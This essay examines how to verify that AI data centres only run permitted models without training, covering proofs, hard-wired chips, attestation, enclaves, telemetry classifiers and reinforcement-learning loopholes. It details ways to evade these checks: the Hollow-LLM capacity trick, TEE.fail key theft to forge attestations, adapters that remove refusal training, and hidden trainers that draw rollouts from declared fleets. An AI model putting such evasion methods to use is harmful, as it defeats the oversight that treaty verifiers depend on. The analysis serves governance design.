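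The default settings are also too lenient for a treaty. They are meant to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. An operator could skip or falsify just under half the computation in every answer and still pass. Reducing that allowance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computing.

### Secrets and software bugs

Solberg's system doesn't hide the weights. A verifier could reconstruct them from about 19,000 proofs, which is less than a week's worth at 3,000 proofs a day. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's commitment also expires, but only after 688,127 batches.

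The customer's text could stay secret as well. Solberg shows how to prove inside the same system that some data has a particular BLAKE3 hash. This takes less than 3 microseconds per 64 bytes, which adds about half a millisecond for a 12-kilobyte request. An operator could then prove that the hidden prompt and answer match the hashes the network tap recorded. Nobody appears to have combined the two technologies yet.

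A programmer may also leave out one of a proof system's equations, which could let an operator prove a false statement without anybody noticing. Such errors have occurred in earlier zero-knowledge software. Anthropic used a proof checker to verify FlashProve's protocol but only tested the programs that implement it. Both sides of a treaty would have to examine those programs line by line.

### Which question the proof answers

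Zero-knowledge proofs are the best of the three methods at telling one model from another without exposing either. The allowed-model list would contain the commitment to each permitted model, and the operator would prove that its answer came from one of those models. Someone has to check that each commitment belongs to the right model, because a dishonest operator could compute it from different weights. Anyone can check a public model by repeating the calculation, but an independent body would have to check a secret one during registration.

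Proofs are less direct evidence that no training took place. Song points out that they show that the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not what each chip did. They leave the same gap as replay, since an operator could answer customers' queries honestly and train on the same pod when it would otherwise be idle.

An operator could use proofs to hide spare capacity. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a model appears large but needs very little computing because its weights contain many zeros or follow regular patterns. The operator could declare that this model fully occupied its chips, give a valid proof for every answer, and use the time saved to train another model. An allowed-model list would prevent this if the body that registers each model checks that it needs as much computing as its size suggests.

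Proving that a training run followed agreed rules is a separate, harder problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a system for this and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The system would be of little use in an inference-only facility, but it could matter once an agreement allowed some training to resume.

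## Putting the limit in the chip

Bandwidth caps, replay and proofs don't stop a pod from training a model by itself when it is otherwise idle. A chip that can't change the model it runs would prevent this, and inspectors would have less to watch. In the strictest designs, a model's weights are part of the chip's wiring. Chips sold for inference still load weights from memory, so they give a weaker guarantee. Ordinary accelerators can do any kind of work, so they would have to block unapproved programs or at least report what they run.

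### Models fixed in the circuit

An ordinary accelerator keeps the model's weights in memory and fetches them repeatedly as it generates text. A chip with fixed weights doesn't need to fetch them, because each weight is part of the circuit that multiplies by it. The companies and researchers working on such chips want speed and low power consumption, and arms control does not seem to have been a motive.

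By February 2026, Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, had a working chip that permanently contains Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their network tests. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, announced the chip in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. By the company's own measurements, it generates 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest competitor. To make the model fit, Taalas rounded the weights to three or six bits each, which made the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU.

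A new model needs a new chip, but only two of the chip's metal layers have to change, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Taalas says it can go from finished weights to working cards in two months, and that customising the chips for a model costs about 1% as much as training it. For a model that cost $500 million to train, that would be $5 million.

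Size is the main limitation so far. Taalas's first chip holds 8 billion weights and is already about as large as chip factories can make. The company expected its next generation to hold 20 billion per chip, in which case DeepSeek-R1 would take 34 chips. It planned to have a leading model running across several of these chips by the end of 2026.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, describe a larger system on paper. Its 16 chips hold gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Each weight is a 4-bit number and so has one of only 16 possible values. Instead of giving every weight its own multiplier, the design routes all the inputs that share a weight value, a, to the same place. There the circuit adds them up and multiplies once:

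a·x₁ + a·x₂ + … + a·xₙ = a(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The model then consists entirely of the pattern of wires in the chip's upper metal layers. The other layers are identical on all 16 chips, so the factory can print them with the same photomasks, which are the stencils for each layer. This matters because masks are expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward design would need $6 billion worth of them, while theirs would cost $184 million to develop and another $44.3 million for each later version of the weights.

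Nobody has manufactured this system. In simulation it generates about 250,000 tokens per second, 5,555 times the paper's figure for an H100. That figure is only 45 tokens per second, about what a single chatbot user might see, but a busy GPU serves many users at once. The estimated cost advantage is smaller, with the system producing 8.6 times as much text per dollar as H100s over three years if it gets new weights every year. If the simulated speed is right, about 740 of these systems could process Google's 480 trillion tokens a month, provided that a mid-sized model and short conversations were good enough.

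Other researchers have designed chips that store weights in read-only memory, mostly for phones and similar devices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitROM*, calculate that earlier designs would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon for a model with 7 billion weights. Their own design saves space by allowing only three values per weight and storing two weights in each transistor. Taalas fits a slightly larger model into about 8 square centimetres, so chip area no longer seems a fundamental obstacle.

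### What the owner can still change

Training in the usual sense is impossible on these chips, because there is nowhere to write a new weight. But customers want to adapt a model to their own work, so the designers leave some room for changes. Taalas lets them choose the length of the context and load low-rank adapters. These leave a fixed matrix W as it is and add a small correction to its output:

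y = Wx + B(Ax)

The matrix A reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and B expands the list to full length again. If the list has 16 numbers and W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W. Zhang and colleagues' design also accepts adapters, as does *ROMA* (2025), another read-only-memory accelerator. Liu and colleagues keep the conversation cache in ordinary memory, along with the table that converts each token into numbers.

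An operator can use an adapter to specialise a model or remove its trained refusal of dangerous requests, but not to turn a model with 8 billion weights into a leading one. A facility with only fixed chips could therefore come close to proving the strongest claim its operator could make, that the facility runs only models on an agreed list. Enforcing a rule against any modification would still require someone to check the adapters.

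The operator would probably have to train the adapters on other hardware. The usual method needs a backward pass through the fixed layers, which involves multiplying by the transpose of each layer's weight matrix, Wᵀ. The fixed circuit in Liu and colleagues' design can't do this because its wires lead only from a layer's inputs to its outputs.

Each chip also has a unit that relates the tokens of a conversation to one another. This unit multiplies numbers that change with every request, so in principle it could do some of the arithmetic for training a different, small model. It takes up only 3.4% of the chip's area, but a verifier would still want the unit's program to be as fixed as the weights.

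Fixed chips also help a verifier because an operator who wanted to serve a forbidden model would need an advanced chip factory to make new chips, which would take about two months. Few such factories exist, and a treaty could monitor them. Honest operators would face the same delay and would have to replace their hardware for every new model, which may be acceptable once a year but hardly every few weeks.

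It is less clear whether anyone will be able to buy a rack that contains only fixed chips. AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (Park, 2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which is conditional. A data centre full of these combined systems would still contain many chips that can train models.

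### Chips sold for inference

Google now makes one chip mainly for training, the TPU 8t, and another mainly for inference, the TPU 8i. Nvidia sells the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips designed to generate tokens very quickly. All of these load their weights from memory, so an operator can change the model in seconds. Too little memory, overly coarse number formats, missing operations or slow links between chips might keep someone from training on them.

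The table shows what would be possible if memory were the only limit, assuming 8 to 16 bytes per weight and no memory set aside for intermediate results. The specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* and Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*.

| Hardware | Fast memory | Peak operations per second | Largest model it could train | Units needed to train DeepSeek-R1 |
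|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t, one chip | 216 GB | 12.6 × 10^15 (4-bit) | 13.5–27 billion weights | 25–50 |
| TPU 8i, one chip | 288 GB | 10.1 × 10^15 (4-bit) | 18–36 billion weights | 19–38 |
| Groq 3 LPX, one rack | 128 GB | 315 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 8–16 billion weights | 42–84 |

Google's inference chip, the 8i, has more memory than its training chip, the 8t, because the caches of long conversations take up a lot of space. A training run would therefore fit on fewer 8i chips than 8t chips. The 8i has four-fifths of the 8t's peak speed, so training on it would take only about 25% longer if peak speed were the only limit. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 1,000 8i chips would pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold where the MIRI draft's ban begins, in less than 12 days.

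The links between chips are not an obvious obstacle either. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that the company designed the 8i's network layout for the communication needs of reasoning models, and the 8t's for training models with trillions of weights. But the 8i also has a special engine for collective operations, in which many chips combine their results, as they do when pooling gradients during training.

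Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* markets the 8i for "post-training and inference" and for reinforcement learning. Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. This doesn't prove that customers compute gradients on the 8i, because much of reinforcement learning is generating attempts at a task, and another chip could compute the gradients. But Google doesn't claim that the chip can't train, and a verifier has no reason to assume that it can't.

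The Groq rack is a harder case. Its chips keep everything in SRAM, a very fast but bulky kind of memory, and each has only half a gigabyte. Just serving DeepSeek-R1 in 8-bit form would take six racks. But one rack does arithmetic nearly as fast as Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. At half its peak speed, it would reach the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 hours, if someone wrote the software to train a small model on it.

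Small on-chip memory has not prevented training elsewhere. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that also relies on SRAM. In 2023 the company trained a language model with 13 billion weights on these chips by streaming the weights in from external memory. That required purpose-built links, so it doesn't show that a Groq rack could do the same. No one seems to have published an attempt to train on one.

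As with Taalas's technology, the more immediate problem is the hardware used alongside the Groq chips. According to Techzine, Nvidia's Rubin GPUs process the prompt and the Groq chips generate the answer. Nvidia calls the accompanying GPU rack "flexible, general-purpose". A facility that used the system as intended would therefore be able to train models on its GPUs, regardless of what the Groq chips could do.

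Even less is known about Etched, a start-up whose chip is hard-wired to perform the sequence of operations in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Etched, reports that the trading firm Jane Street has received the first rack and is using it. There seems to be no public test of whether an Etched chip can train models.

Coarse number formats make training harder. A typical training update is far too small to move a 4-bit weight from one of its 16 values to the next. Developers solve this by applying updates to a more precise master copy of the weights and rounding it for each forward pass. In 2025 Nvidia reported training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, with most of the arithmetic in a 4-bit format. An inference chip could be used for training in the same way if an ordinary processor beside it kept the master copy, though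 moving the weights back and forth would take time.

An inference chip also has all the basic operations that training needs. The backward pass uses the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass. The most common optimiser also divides one running average by the square root of another, but a language model already does a similar division in every layer when it normalises its intermediate results. A manufacturer could still refuse to supply training software, but a state could write its own.

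So chips of this kind can still train models, though perhaps inefficiently. Nobody seems to have measured the slowdown factor for any of them, but nothing in their specifications suggests that it would be near 1,000 for models that fit in their memory.

### Training with forward passes only

Suppose a manufacturer did build a chip that couldn't run a backward pass. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* that this would not rule out all training. Their method, MeZO, nudges all the weights θ slightly in a random direction z, measures the model's error L, then nudges them the opposite way and measures again. The difference between the errors shows how steep the slope is in that direction:

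g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the nudge. The program then moves the weights a small distance along z, in the direction that lowers the loss. It needs no gradients or optimiser state, so it uses about as much memory as inference. On a single A100 with 80 gigabytes, the method could fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion for ordinary fine-tuning. In tests on models of up to 66 billion weights, its results on most tasks were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

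The method's weakness is that each step explores only one direction out of billions. On average, a random direction in a space with d dimensions captures 1/d of the gradient's squared length. Fine-tuning can succeed anyway because a finished model needs only a small adjustment. Training a large model from scratch this way would take an impractical number of steps.

Forward-only training is therefore little threat to an agreement that limits the size of new models, but it matters for one that forbids changing the permitted models. An operator who can rewrite the weights can still fine-tune a model on a chip that cannot run the backward pass. On a chip with fixed weights, forward-only training could train only the adapters. No one seems to have published an experiment that tries this on such a chip.

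### Signed weights and code

An ordinary accelerator could enforce an allowed-model list by refusing to run anything without a valid digital signature. Phones and game consoles already protect their software this way. The manufacturer puts a public key into the chip, which uses it to check the signature on the first program that runs when the power comes on. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the inference software, which checks the weights before loading them. An error in any of these programs may let an operator run unsigned code.

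Signing only the code would block an ordinary training program but not forward-only training, which can use approved inference code with slightly altered weights. To block that too, the chip would have to check the weights and any adapters, and prevent anyone from changing them in memory.

Anyone who holds the signing key can approve a training program, and a government might order a company in its own country to hand the key over. Requiring signatures from both sides of an agreement would remove that danger, but either side could then block routine software updates.

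A related idea, offline licensing, would make chips stop working unless their owners regularly obtained a new licence. James Petrie proposed it for export controls. A licence limits how long a chip can run but not what it runs, so it would help enforce an inference-only rule mainly as a penalty, because the licensing body could refuse new licences to offenders.

### Enclaves and attestation

A chip can also report what it runs instead of restricting it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that, if it works, not even the machine's owner can read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about itself and its software. A check would go like this:

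1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and, if the software is set up for it, the weights.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
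5. The verifier looks for the hashes on the allowed-model list.

This is appealing because it takes seconds, reveals neither the weights nor any customer's data, and works on hardware already on sale. But an attestation only reports what a chip is running and does not restrict it. The Google Cloud page advertises another chip, the TPU 8tx, for both confidential inference and small-scale training. A protected chip can train in private as easily as it can serve customers, so the verifier must require evidence of approved software at every check.

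The main reason for doubt is the physical security of enclaves. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from servers with fully updated Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. They could then make work on Nvidia GPUs appear protected when it wasn't. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against people with physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for products meant to protect customers from remote attackers, but in an inference-only facility the suspected cheat is the owner, who has physical access.

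The attack also shows why the signature is a valuable target, since a verifier can't tell a genuine attestation from a false one signed with a stolen key. The verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register of chips and asking all of them to answer at the same moment, because an attacker could not then plausibly use one key to answer for many machines.

A chip's manufacturer issues the certificates, so without stealing anything it could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, or for one that misreports its software. China would have to trust American companies to attest honestly for most of the chips in American data centres, and the United States would have to trust Chinese companies in the same way. This is less of a problem in agreements between a company and its regulator, since the chip's manufacturer is usually neither of them. In a treaty between rivals, attestation would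 be useful evidence, but not enough on its own to certify a data centre.

### A separate processor that enforces the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, FlexHEG, intended to avoid relying on the accelerator's maker. It adds a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors how the accelerator is used and can enforce agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. Anyone could examine the design, and the parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

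For an inference-only facility, the guarantee processor could hash the weights as they arrive and release the accelerator only if the hash is on the allowed-model list. This check looks fast enough to be practical. The network card in Amodo Design's tests hashed about 20 gigabytes per second, and at that rate filling the 288 gigabytes of memory on a TPU 8i would take about 14 seconds. Checking everything the accelerator does afterwards would be far harder, because the TPU 8i reads its memory at up to 8,600 gigabytes per second, more than 400 times as fast. The guarantee processor would instead have to lock the part of the memory that holds the weights. This would give an ordinary accelerator something like the fixed weights of a Taalas chip, except that the parties could agree to unlock the memory.

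The guarantee processor could also enforce a bandwidth cap inside the enclosure, where the operator couldn't reach the cables. That would make an ordinary accelerator part of a "Fixed Set".

The scheme then depends on the enclosure and the factory. A state could take as many enclosures as it liked into a laboratory and practise opening them until it could do so without setting off an alarm. The open design helps only if the chips in the racks match it, and whoever manufactures them could add a hidden weakness. Both sides would need to take chips at random and compare them with the design under a microscope. This is easier for a small, simple processor than for a modern accelerator, which is the best argument for keeping the two separate. But the accelerator is still inside the enclosure, and locking the memory achieves little if the accelerator has a hidden way to accept new weights. FlexHEG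 remains a proposal, and a version that could withstand attack by a state is probably years away.

### Recognising training from power and temperature

Before any of this hardware exists, a verifier might learn something from the measurements that GPUs already make of themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these, recorded once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the GPU and reveals nothing directly about the weights or the data. An earlier system, WAVE, used much more detailed measurements to tell different kinds of inference apart, but collecting them slowed the work by a factor of 13 to 54.

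The two researchers collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, in machines ranging from a laptop to a server with eight B200s. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs included models with up to 70 billion weights. For 49 of the workloads, the researchers separately checked the reported power with a smart plug at the wall socket.

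They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts each 30-second stretch of measurements into training or not training.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% |
| Share of training that the classifier recognised | 98.9% |
| Share of other work that it mistook for training | 3.1% |
| Accuracy with 5 seconds of data instead of 30 | 98.15% |
| Accuracy on a GPU model missing from its training data | over 99% |
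| Average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of disguised training | 95.2% |

The result for unfamiliar GPUs comes from a classifier trained on data from the other eight GPU models. A classifier trained only on a laptop or desktop GPU was often right less than half the time on data-centre hardware, so a verifier would need examples from many machines. In the hardest disguised case, the share recognised fell to 43%.

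These results are impressive, but even a low error rate would produce many false alarms in a large facility. Suppose 200 of a facility's 200,000 GPUs are secretly training and the rest are serving customers. At any moment, the classifier would correctly flag about 198 GPUs and wrongly flag about 6,100, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. Waiting for repeated alarms from the same GPU would solve this if the errors were random. But a legitimate workload that always resembles training would keep raising alarms, and inspectors would have to examine it by other means.

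Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest signal to hide. Training on a text uses about three times as much energy as reading it, because of the backward pass. But the nine measurements don't include the number of tokens, and a GPU that is busy serving customers also draws a lot of power. Energy would be more informative alongside a tap's record of the traffic, because the operator would have to explain why a pod used three times as much energy as its declared tokens required.

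These measurements can be false, because the operator's own machines report them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read them, a signed channel to the verifier and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. It would therefore depend on much the same protected hardware as attestation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that don't require trusting the chip's own counters, by measuring timing and memory behaviour that reflects real activity. So far these signals indicate how heavily a GPU is working, but a verifier needs to know more than that, because an honest inference facility also keeps its GPUs busy.

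## The objection that inference feeds training

Bandwidth caps, replay, proofs and special chips are all meant to show that a facility runs models without training them. Sceptics object that a facility could honestly pass every such test and still help make AI more capable. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and generating those attempts is inference. They also use inference to write training data for other models and to help with AI research.

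### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run on a model with 32 billion weights. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and programming problems. A checking program scored all 4,096 answers, and the training program used the scores to adjust the weights. The adjusted model then wrote the next batch. Writing the answers takes only forward passes, and the run used standard inference software to do it.

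The training program compares each answer's score, r, with the average score μ for the same problem and the standard deviation σ:

(r − μ) / σ

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, although the answers took just as much computation to generate.

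Several publications report what share of the work is generation. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and adds its own test. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives the costs of training two small language models. *SortedRL* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025) propose ways to speed up generation.

| Run | Share of time or computing resources spent on generation |
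|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, short first stage | 23% and 37% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, ordinary answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% |
| *SortedRL*, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 70% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, long second stage | 81% and 87% |
| *History Rhymes*, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% (code) and 91% (mathematics) |
| *History Rhymes*, answers of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

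The share rises with the length of the answers, so it will probably grow as models take on longer tasks. Reinforcement learning can also account for most of the computing a developer uses for training. The long reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued training on text, fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences combined.

Generation's share of the arithmetic can be much smaller than its share of chip time. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if a developer trained once on everything the model wrote, generation would be only a quarter of the total. Developers also discard many attempts that teach the model little, which raises generation's share. Jaghouar and colleagues report 4 to 4.5 times as much arithmetic for generation as for updates. Generation takes so long because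 the model produces tokens one at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle, and because chips that finish early often wait for the longest answers. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in ordinary training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. A cheat with few hidden chips would care mainly about chip time, which is what most of the figures in the table measure.

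### Runs that split the work between distant machines

Generation is easy to move to another building because each attempt is independent of the others. In the run that Jaghouar and colleagues describe, volunteers around the world generated the answers on their own machines, while a central cluster updated the weights. Each new version of the model was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers. Training continued in the meantime because answers from a version two steps old were still useful.

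The gains were modest, partly because the starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about two points. The run is good evidence that the work can be split this way, but weaker evidence of how much such training can achieve.

Later systems have a similar structure. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) runs training and generation as separate services that can run in different clusters. *AuroraRL* (2026) spreads generation over several regions and cloud providers and sends out only the roughly 1% of weights that change at each update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a platform where independent contributors generate attempts for one central trainer.

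Fireworks AI, which sells inference services, gives a commercial example in a promotional account. It says the software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 this way, with reinforcement learning that ran across three or four clusters around the world and reused some of the capacity that served customers.

### A small hidden trainer and a large declared fleet

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* applies this to verification. Clymer supposes that a cheat has hidden 5% of its computing power and keeps the other 95% in declared facilities. The hidden chips would calculate the updates, and the declared ones would generate the attempts. Since generation can take about 95% of the time in reinforcement learning, training might continue almost as efficiently as before. The cheat would still have to get new versions of the model into the declared facilities and attempts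 out of them. Clymer thinks current prototypes are loose enough to allow both, so they would probably fail to slow training.

How much the declared facilities add depends on how many chips are hidden. Let u be the hidden share of the world's computing power and g the share of chip time that reinforcement learning spends on generation. The hidden chips can then calculate the updates for a total effort of

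u / (1 − g)

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Share of chip time spent on generation | Total effort if 0.1% is hidden | If 1.5% is hidden | If 5% is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 95% | 2% | 30% | 100% |

In the last row, the declared facilities multiply the hidden project's effort by 20. Making ordinary training a thousand times slower in those facilities wouldn't prevent this, because they would do no ordinary training.

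The table assumes that every declared chip takes part and that the links cause no delay, both of which favour the cheat. A bandwidth cap would cause long delays. The 62 gigabytes that took 14 minutes to reach the volunteers would take 1.7 hours at 10 megabytes per second, and a week at 100 kilobytes per second. The table also covers only reinforcement learning. A new model first has to learn from a huge body of text, and the hidden chips would have to do that training alone.

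### What the allowed-model list blocks

A list of permitted models is the most direct reply to this argument. Reinforcement learning needs attempts from the current model or a very recent version, and every step changes the model. A step took about 22 minutes in the run by Jaghouar and colleagues, and 8 to 15 minutes in the long stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*. None of the updated versions would be on the list, so inspectors who replayed their answers with the permitted model would find mismatches. Exact replay would work best, because each step changes the weights only slightly and a check that accepts near matches might miss the difference.

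Inspectors might not need replay if both sides set up the machines together. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests putting the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each one to run a known model.

Even with the list, a cheat could use a permitted model to generate attempts, score them, and train a hidden model on the best. But the improved model would have to generate its own attempts on the hidden chips, unless it was also added to the list. Each new approval would allow another round of this training, so an agreement would have to limit how often the list can change.

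### Three thresholds

Clymer also proposes three technical thresholds and thinks meeting any one of them would probably make this kind of training impractical with current methods.

One measure is to account for more than 95% of a facility's computation by comparing the declared work with what the machines could have done. That would leave less than 5% for generating secret attempts. Clymer chose the 5% figure because a cheater might have about that much hidden computing power anyway, and so would gain little from the declared facilities.

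If fewer chips are hidden, the threshold has to be stricter. With 1.5% hidden and 95% of chip time spent on generation, accounting for all but 5% of the declared computation reduces the total effort from 30% of the world's computing power to about 6.4%. With only 0.1% hidden, the hidden chips can calculate updates for declared facilities with no more than 1.9% of the world's computing power, so a 5% gap in the accounts wouldn't restrict them at all. To keep the declared facilities from contributing more than the hidden chips, inspectors would have to account for about 99.9% of the computation.

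The machines' memory could also be wiped every few minutes, which would erase a new version of the model before it finished arriving. The permitted model would then be reloaded through a separate fast channel. Clymer calculates that under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, even a 3-gigabyte part of a model would take about eight hours to arrive. But under a cap of 10 megabytes per second, which suits a modern rack better, the same part would take five minutes.

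The last threshold is to keep covert channels below 0.01% of a facility's output, so that a cheater could smuggle out only about one attempt in 10,000. Clymer cites an experiment in which results began to suffer when the developers trained on only one attempt in 16, and knows of no published method that discards nearly as many attempts as this threshold would require. Clymer puts the leak in current prototypes at about 1%, which would have to fall by a factor of 100 to meet the threshold. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that inexact replay leaks 0.1 bits per token, or about 0.6% of a 17-bit token, which would have to fall by a factor of about 60.

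When the post first appeared, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds and called memory wipes "maybe impractical". Clymer now thinks, according to a later addition to the post, that engineers could develop such measures at short notice. The addition names re-running outputs as probably workable, along with checking that declared work accounts for nearly all of a machine's memory, but it doesn't name memory wipes.

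Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these measures, if they could at all. If AI systems were already doing research very quickly, they might find new training methods much sooner.

### Data and research from permitted models

The thresholds and the list target undeclared models. Text from a permitted model passes every check because the facility is supposed to produce it. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* assumes that running a fixed, fairly weak model at scale is safe, but concedes that this may be wrong if the output makes very good training data. The assumption may also be wrong if the permitted model is already powerful.

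Training on another model's answers can work well. For comparison, Jaghouar and colleagues used a model with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It scored 69.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 78.6% for DeepSeek-R1. A large facility with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could produce a trillion tokens of such data in about 42 minutes, and they would fit on a 2-terabyte disk.

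No hardware limit can distinguish a worked solution meant for a student from the same solution meant for a training set. An agreement would need a rule about how people may use the output, which inspectors would have to enforce where training takes place. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues provides a way to do this. It would require developers to submit all their training data and code before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors could refuse permission. That covers declared runs, but a hidden project could still use the data.

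AI research raises a similar problem, because the same model can write software for a bank or design a new training algorithm. Cankaya calls using permitted models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect. An agreement could also ban using models for AI research, but inspectors would again have to judge the replayed text.

The two main plans treat research differently. The MIRI draft would restrict it, whether people or models do the work. Plan A would make research findings and better algorithms public, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Publication makes it harder for one side to gain a secret lead, but it also lets everyone build on the results.

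### Small experiments inside one rack

Much AI research doesn't require a large training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that companies use a lot of computing power on experiments at various scales before they train the model they release. Clymer warns that developers could run thousands of such experiments in parallel, each inside one rack. Only the results would need to leave the rack, so a bandwidth cap would hardly limit them.

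Clymer gives the example of training a model about the size of GPT-3 on every rack of 100 GPUs every few hours. That seems far too fast if the model gets as much training as GPT-3 did. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. A rack of 72 accelerators would take about seven weeks to do that much computation if each sustained 10^15 operations per second.

But the same rack could train a model with 3 billion weights on 60 billion tokens in about four hours. A facility with 200,000 GPUs has almost 2,800 such racks and could finish about 16,000 of these training runs a day. If inspectors accounted for 95% of its computation, the remaining 5% would be enough for about 800 a day. It is unclear how much developers could learn from them, since some methods that help small models don't help large ones.

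Hardware checks can reduce the number of experiments, but they would have to cover the inside of every rack. Even then, an agreement would need a rule against the research itself. Each of these experiments takes about 10^21 FLOP, and the MIRI draft allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. For experiments this small, the draft relies on its research restrictions rather than its compute threshold.

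### Getting more from a fixed model

A model can also improve at a task without any change to its weights. It can learn in context, from examples, documents or notes in its prompt, and it can work on a problem for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used test results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from working longer with those from more training. Increasing inference compute 100-fold gave about the same improvement as increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold.

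Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that more inference is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already solve with enough effort. But it describes the data on reinforcement learning as limited, and points out that this training can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved. Developers have also probably become more efficient at reinforcement learning since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

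If Ord is right, hidden training is less of a threat than it appears. By the same relationship, a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning would improve results only about as much as a 4.5-fold increase in inference. But a ban on training would also matter less, because operators could still improve results by increasing inference, which takes a smaller increase in compute for the same gain.

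The MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and other methods that leave the weights unchanged. An agreement that restrained these methods would have to limit how much computation a single task may use, or what agents may do with their notes. A network tap could count the tokens in each conversation, but an agent can divide a long project into many short conversations that share a file, so inspectors would need to know which conversations belong to the same project.

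### What counts as inference

Developers may also start to call more of their work "inference". Generating attempts for reinforcement learning changes no weights in the facility where it happens, so a company could truthfully say that it trains no models there. Fireworks AI already says that production and training can share inference capacity.

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, and gives reinforcement learning and repeated self-play as examples. On a natural reading, the definition includes generating attempts, even if the updates happen in another country. The draft would also prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, a limit that one rack could reach in 16 days. It doesn't specify whether the FLOP used to generate attempts count towards that limit, and a real treaty would have to specify this.

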